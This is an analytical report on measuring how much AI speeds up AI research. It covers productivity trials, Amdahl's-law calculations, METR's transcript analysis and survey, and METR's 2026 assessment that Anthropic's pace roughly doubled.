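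A trial that measures the right outcome is hard to optimize against even if it is fast and cheap. If the trial counts all the time people need for their own future work, including reviews and later repairs, a company that optimizes for it has to make people faster. Cheaper trials therefore make it more important to check quality and to follow up on the work months later. It is uncertain how well this resistance would hold up under pressure, because there is no public record of a company trying to train a model against a productivity trial.

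### Whether a valid result could encourage automation

A measure that is hard to game can still be a harmful target. If customers or investors came to judge models by how much they speed up researchers, companies would compete to increase that speedup. Some of the effort spent chasing a flawed benchmark is wasted, but a company that improves its result in a valid trial has accelerated AI research, which is what the trial was supposed to warn about.

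Detailed results would help such a company most. For example, OpenAI's success rates for different kinds of research task suggest where further automation has the most room to grow. OpenAI writes that its reporting should not be taken as an intention to pursue full recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of future AI, but a competitor could use the same figures to decide what to automate next.

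An outside trial probably has little effect at present. AI companies already have strong reasons to speed up their own research, and they learn more from records of their employees' daily work with agents than they would from a trial of 250 tasks. The danger would increase if trials became public rankings of models. Evaluators could reduce it by publishing the overall estimate and its interval but giving the breakdown by type of work only to people who need it for oversight.

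Attaching obligations to a high result, as Anthropic's threshold does, creates the opposite incentive. A company that must add safeguards or slow down at 2x has less reason to advertise a large speedup and more reason to run a trial that will not detect one. Before the trial begins, an evaluator therefore needs control over the sample size, the choice of participants and the decision to publish.

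## Whether the trials gave warning in 2025 and 2026

A warning about AI R&D acceleration has to concern the overall pace of research, and a large gain on the tasks in a trial may raise that pace only a little.

### From one person's speed to the pace of research

Suppose AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor s and leaves the rest unchanged. If the pieces of work follow one another, then

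overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times as fast, that part takes f / s of the original total time and the rest still takes 1 − f. For example, if AI doubles the speed of half the work, the whole takes 0.5 + 0.25, or 0.75, of the original time, which makes it 1.33 times as fast. Even if AI did that half instantly, the whole would be only twice as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

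| Share of work affected | Overall, if tasks go 1.5x | If 2x | If 5x | If 12x | Task speedup needed for 2x overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.11x | 1.18x | 1.32x | 1.38x | Impossible |
| 50% | 1.20x | 1.33x | 1.67x | 1.85x | Infinite |
| 70% | 1.30x | 1.54x | 2.27x | 2.79x | 3.5x |
| 90% | 1.43x | 1.82x | 3.57x | 5.71x | 2.25x |

The share f is the fraction of the work that AI affects, measured by the time the work would take without AI. It is easy to confuse with the share of the day people spend using AI. METR gives the example of a researcher who codes with Claude Code for four hours, four times as fast as by hand, and spends four hours in meetings. She does 20 hours' worth of work in eight hours, a speedup of 2.5x. She uses AI for half the day, but the coding would have taken 16 of the 20 hours without it, so f is 0.8. Entering 0.5 in the formula would give a speedup of only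 1.6x.

Computing power sets a further limit. Writing the code for a training run faster doesn't shorten the run itself. If AI lets a team write 300 experiments a week but its chips can run only 100, the team can pick the 100 most promising, but it doesn't learn three times as much. METR had thought a marked acceleration of Anthropic's overall progress would be surprising, given diminishing returns and the dependence on growing computing power.

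The value of s from a trial of open-source developers also may not apply to a laboratory. A researcher testing a new idea often writes code from scratch that nobody will maintain, and AI probably helps more with that than with changes to a ten-year-old project. She may also have a stronger, unreleased model and a much larger budget for agents. But she spends time choosing experiments and waiting for results, so f may be smaller for her.

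AI can also change which work people do. According to Brinsa, one Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. The formula leaves out this gain because it assumes a fixed list of work. Counting every extra experiment as if the team would otherwise have done it by hand would overstate the gain, because the skipped ideas were presumably the less promising ones.

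### Evidence from transcripts

In July 2025, METR reported a slowdown in its first developer trial. By February 2026, it considered the data from its second trial unreliable. That month it also published its analysis of Claude Code transcripts, which it had begun partly because trials were becoming more expensive.

Seven members of METR's technical staff had produced the transcripts in January. An AI model summarized each session, and another estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the work the staff member accepted. Failed and abandoned work counted as zero. Dividing these estimates by the time people spent gave time savings of about 1.5x to 13x across the seven.

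METR calls these figures a soft upper bound on the true uplift. It had compared the AI's time estimates with 34 human ones, and they typically differed by a factor of two to three, with the AI's usually longer. If the AI's estimates were double the true time for everyone, the range would fall to 0.75x to 6.5x, and the person with the lowest figure would have lost time. Staff who estimated their own time savings for a few days also gave lower figures than the AI did.

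Some of the time saved was on work of little value. One person reviewed eight code changes and judged that three and a half of them would not have happened without AI. Those made up about 47% of the estimated time to do all eight by hand. If they were worthless, a measured saving of 4x would be a real gain of only 2.1x. METR calls such jobs "Cadillac tasks". They are presumably worth something, so the real gain would be higher than 2.1x.

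The person with the largest savings ran at least 2.3 main agents at once on average, while the others ran between 1.05 and 1.5. METR concluded that its trials may understate what AI can do because developers in them did one task at a time. But the comparison covers only seven people, and the person with the largest savings may have differed from the rest in other ways.

The transcripts suggest much larger gains than the second trial did, but both can be roughly right. Developers kept many of the tasks that suit AI best out of the trial, while the transcripts contain only tasks for which people chose AI. The effect on all of a programmer's work is probably between the two, although METR's staff and the open-source developers may also have benefited from AI by different amounts.

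The transcript analysis came out within about two months of the first work it covered, and nobody had to give up AI for it. A company could repeat it every month and watch for growth in the time saved, since a constant error in the AI's estimates would cancel out. But if models make people take on more "Cadillac tasks", which they would not do without AI, the measured savings will rise even when useful output does not.

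### A survey of value and speed

In May, METR published its survey of 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. METR asked them separately about speed (how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI) and value (how much more useful work they were producing). Someone who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour may save a day's work but add little value to her project.

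The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on the wording. METR considers value closer to what matters for AI R&D acceleration. On one of the value questions, the median respondent put the gain at 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, and expected 2.5x a year later.

If people overstate their gains by the same proportion each year, the increase from 1.3x to 2x still implies that AI's effect grew by about 1.5x in a year, which would be useful early evidence. But respondents gave both figures at the same time, and someone who thinks AI has improved a lot may remember the earlier benefit as smaller than it seemed then.

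The sample was also far from random. About 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and many other respondents came from its staff's professional networks. METR examined seven people who had claimed gains of at least 10x on two or more value questions. It could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew that participants' beliefs in the first trial had differed from the measured results.

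METR still recommends such surveys to AI companies because they are cheap and easy to run internally. It suggests asking managers or people who study productivity, who may judge a team's gains better than individual members do. It also suggests using large enough samples. Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 used surveys of fewer than 20 people, while the card for Mythos reported a Slack poll of 130.

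### Anthropic's figures in autumn 2026

Anthropic's later estimates rose quickly. In September, its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speedup of at least 1.5x, according to thezvi. The Claude Haiku 5.5 card then reported 1.7x, and METR's figure in November was 1.9x. METR said its figure was higher than the Haiku card's because it included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae. The increase from 1.7x to 1.9x therefore partly reflects more complete data rather than a speedup between the two publications.

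METR later judged that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Brinsa reports that in the private version, which outsiders did not see, Anthropic thought its central estimate of just below 2x was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor exceeded two.

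### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29 and published it on November 5. They had benchmark scores, surveys, interviews, and data on training, headcount and spending on agents, but they did not try the unreleased models themselves. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people, which comes to roughly 28 person-weeks. A small trial could take as much staff time.

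The main measurement was the 1.9x growth rate of Anthropic's scores on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Brinsa notes that the published interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of models to include in the trend. The estimate also ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x under different assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

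Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4x, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look too fast. Anthropic may also tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the combined figure less informative about Anthropic. Both 1.1x and 1.4x lie outside the published interval, so the interval understates the uncertainty from the choice of method.

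A single jump can also make a trend steeper. If one unusually large model raised the scores and progress then returned to its old rate, the year's average would still look fast. thezvi writes that anyone who looks only at public models can argue that this happened with Mythos, but that the unreleased models make this much harder to argue. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express. Their scores made a lasting change of pace more plausible than a jump.

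The estimate that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration is a subjective judgement. METR also thinks that other causes played a large role in late 2025, so AI's share probably grew during the year. The table combines several estimates of the pace with different shares for AI, and applies each share to the increase above 1x.

| Pace compared with before October 2025 | AI's contribution, if it caused 50% of the increase | If 80% | If 100% |
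|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | 1.05x | 1.08x | 1.1x |
| 1.4x | 1.20x | 1.32x | 1.4x |
| 1.9x | 1.45x | 1.72x | 1.9x |
| 2.9x | 1.95x | 2.52x | 2.9x |

These figures measure AI's contribution beyond what it provided during the baseline period. METR used evidence besides the benchmark trend, and most of its team settled on a pace of about 2x. However, the public can check very little of the evidence that would rule out the upper rows.

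METR gave reasons why it might be wrong in either direction. Progress may be slower on work that is messier than benchmark tasks. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually low, which would exaggerate the change. On the other hand, METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, and the index has at times understated models' real-world effects.

The staff estimated a speedup of about 12x in Slack polls, where they voted with emoji. That estimate is compatible with a doubling of the overall pace, because if 55% of the work went 12 times as fast and the rest did not change, the whole would go twice as fast. METR writes that its interviews and surveys are consistent with such a doubling. But by the formula, any individual speedup above 2x is consistent with a doubling for some value of f, the share of the work that is sped up, so this agreement adds little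 evidence that the pace doubled.

### Replies and rival readings

Sam McCandlish replied for Anthropic that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, though it was hard to specify by how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In his statement, which ETV Bharat reproduces, he defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

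The concern is reasonable, but it leaves readers dependent on METR's judgement. That judgement is more credible because METR accepted no payment and controlled its own conclusions, but this doesn't resolve disagreements over interpretation, which arose even within METR's team. thezvi suggests that Congress should obtain the full report of about 100 pages.

The assessment surprised some specialists. thezvi notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. thezvi thinks they should have been less surprised, since the AI companies had been describing the same trend. But companies have reasons to exaggerate, and their public numbers came largely from staff surveys and benchmarks, so it would have been hard to tell an accurate claim from an inflated one.

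Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read her colleagues' report alongside Anthropic's policy, thought the company had already crossed its threshold. Five days after METR published the report, Anthropic said in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). The day before the amendment, Anthropic had said in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the system card concerns a single model and the prospectus concerns the company's expected progress.

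A company that bases the decision on a forecast can act before a measurement is complete. But the timing of the decision then depends on the company's own expectations, which outsiders can't easily check.

OpenAI proposed another measure in November. It published how the perplexity of its models had improved during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and asked other companies to do the same, according to thezvi in *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A company can calculate it with little compute and long before release. But bigger training runs also lower perplexity, and it doesn't measure how much AI helped with the research.

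### Why the trials gave no clear warning

Trials of older coding assistants had found gains, such as the 26% increase in completed tasks at three companies. But before METR's assessment, no published trial had found a clear speedup from the tools of 2025 or 2026.

| Published | Evidence | Result | Randomized? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | METR's first developer trial | 0.84x | Yes |
| February 2026 | METR's second developer trial | 1.22x and 1.04x, neither clearly different from 1x | Yes |
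| February 2026 | METR's transcript analysis | 1.5x to 13x on assisted tasks | No |
| May 2026 | METR's survey | 1.4x to 2x in value, 3x in speed | No |
| August 2026 | Anthropic's public risk report | Below 2x | No |
| September 2026 | Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5x | No |
| Autumn 2026 | Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7x | No |
| November 5, 2026 | METR's assessment | Pace of about 2x | No |
| November 30, 2026 | METR's fixed-task pilot | 1.8x over an older model | Yes |

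In the first half of 2025, there was probably little acceleration to detect. Developers in the first trial finished months before October 2025, when Anthropic's scores began to rise faster. The trial's result may therefore have been correct at the time, and a warning would have been a false alarm. Laboratory researchers might already have been gaining from AI while maintainers of old projects were not. But a large, early gain in the laboratories would probably have changed Anthropic's pace visibly, and no such change appeared.

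The second trial's unclear result is harder to explain because its fieldwork began in August 2025 and continued into the period of faster progress. Low statistical power is part of the reason, especially for the ten returning developers. But the interval for the 47 new recruits was much narrower, and its upper end corresponds to a 1.18x speedup. If AI had made them 1.5 times as fast on the tasks they submitted, the trial would almost certainly have found a speedup.

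Low power therefore can't have hidden a large effect on those tasks. AI may have helped the recruits only a little, or it may have helped mostly with tasks they kept out of the trial. The second explanation has better support, since many developers said they had withheld tasks. Errors in counting hours when several agents ran at once could also have hidden some of the gain. Causes other than AI contributed to Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025, so even an ideal trial might have found a smaller effect then than it would have a year later.

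In 2026, the main problem was the lack of a new result at the time of the assessment. METR spent the months after February changing its design, and the fixed-task pilot came out 25 days after the assessment. If the pilot's lag had been 136 days, like the first trial's, instead of 174, it would have come out on October 23, about two weeks before the assessment. Even then, a 1.8x speedup on one task would have been a reason to investigate rather than a clear alarm.

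Trials outside the laboratories also studied the wrong people and, by the summer, the wrong models, because participants could not use Anthropic's unreleased ones. An outside trial could still have detected gains from public models, and the pilot suggests that those gains were already large in some kinds of work. But an outside trial could not have measured how much further ahead Anthropic's own researchers were.

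The other signals were not quick either. Anthropic's benchmark scores began to rise faster in October 2025, but the estimate of at least 1.5x came eleven months later. Analysts need scores from several new models before they can tell a steeper trend from one good release. Gains show up sooner in surveys, but an alarm based on self-reports might have gone off before there was anything to warn about.

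Unlike the trials, the benchmark trend measures the pace of progress directly, so a threshold of two years' progress in one year can be applied to it without estimating f. But the trend shows only that the pace changed.

### What a trial could have shown about the cause

Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI, and that one researcher thought hiring was probably the largest factor. 80,000 Hours argues that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted. This argument is fairly persuasive for a single breakthrough but weaker for hiring, because new employees keep contributing and a company can keep hiring. METR had access to headcount data, but readers can't see how it ruled out hiring as an explanation.

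A trial inside the company could have separated AI's effect from those of staff numbers, training data and computing power. These would have been the same whether researchers did a task with an older or a newer model, so any difference in speed would have come from the models. The older model would have needed to date from before October 2025 for the trial to measure what newer AI had added since the baseline period, which is what METR's 80% refers to. A trial that compared working with AI to working without it would also have counted the help researchers already had before the pace changed.

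The table shows how much of a 1.9x acceleration different results would explain. The variable f is the share of research time that researchers using the older model spend on work where the newer one makes a difference. The calculation assumes that research progresses in proportion to the time saved.

| Newer model's speedup over the older one | Share explained if f is 50% | If 70% | If 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
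| 1.3x | 14% | 21% | 29% |
| 2x | 37% | 60% | 91% |
| 2.5x | 48% | 80% | More than all of it |

A result of 1.3x would have cast serious doubt on METR's 80% whatever the value of f, while 2.5x would have supported it if newer AI affected about 70% of the work. A trial would need only about 28 tasks to distinguish these results if results varied as much as in METR's first trial, though the company would want to spread the tasks over many people. The company would also have to record how researchers spend their time, because the answer depends as much on f as on s.

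Such a trial might also have given an earlier warning. If newer AI's contribution to Anthropic's pace grew steadily from 1x in October 2025 to 1.72x a year later, it would have been about 1.3x by April 2026. With f at 70%, that means a 1.5x speedup on individual tasks, which a trial of 73 tasks would have an 80% chance of detecting. With prompt analysis, Anthropic could have had the result by early summer, a few months before its 1.5x estimate in the Opus 5.5 card. The signal would have come later if AI's contribution was smaller at first, as METR's account of late 2025 suggests.

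McCandlish's objection would apply less to a published speedup and its interval than to most of what Anthropic redacted. But publishing them would still have left some questions open, because a trial can show that researchers finish experiments sooner without showing how much better the next model becomes as a result. Work that agents do alone is also hard to measure in a trial, because there may be no person whose time it saves. METR saw signs that such work would soon play a larger role, in which case this kind of trial would miss more of the acceleration.
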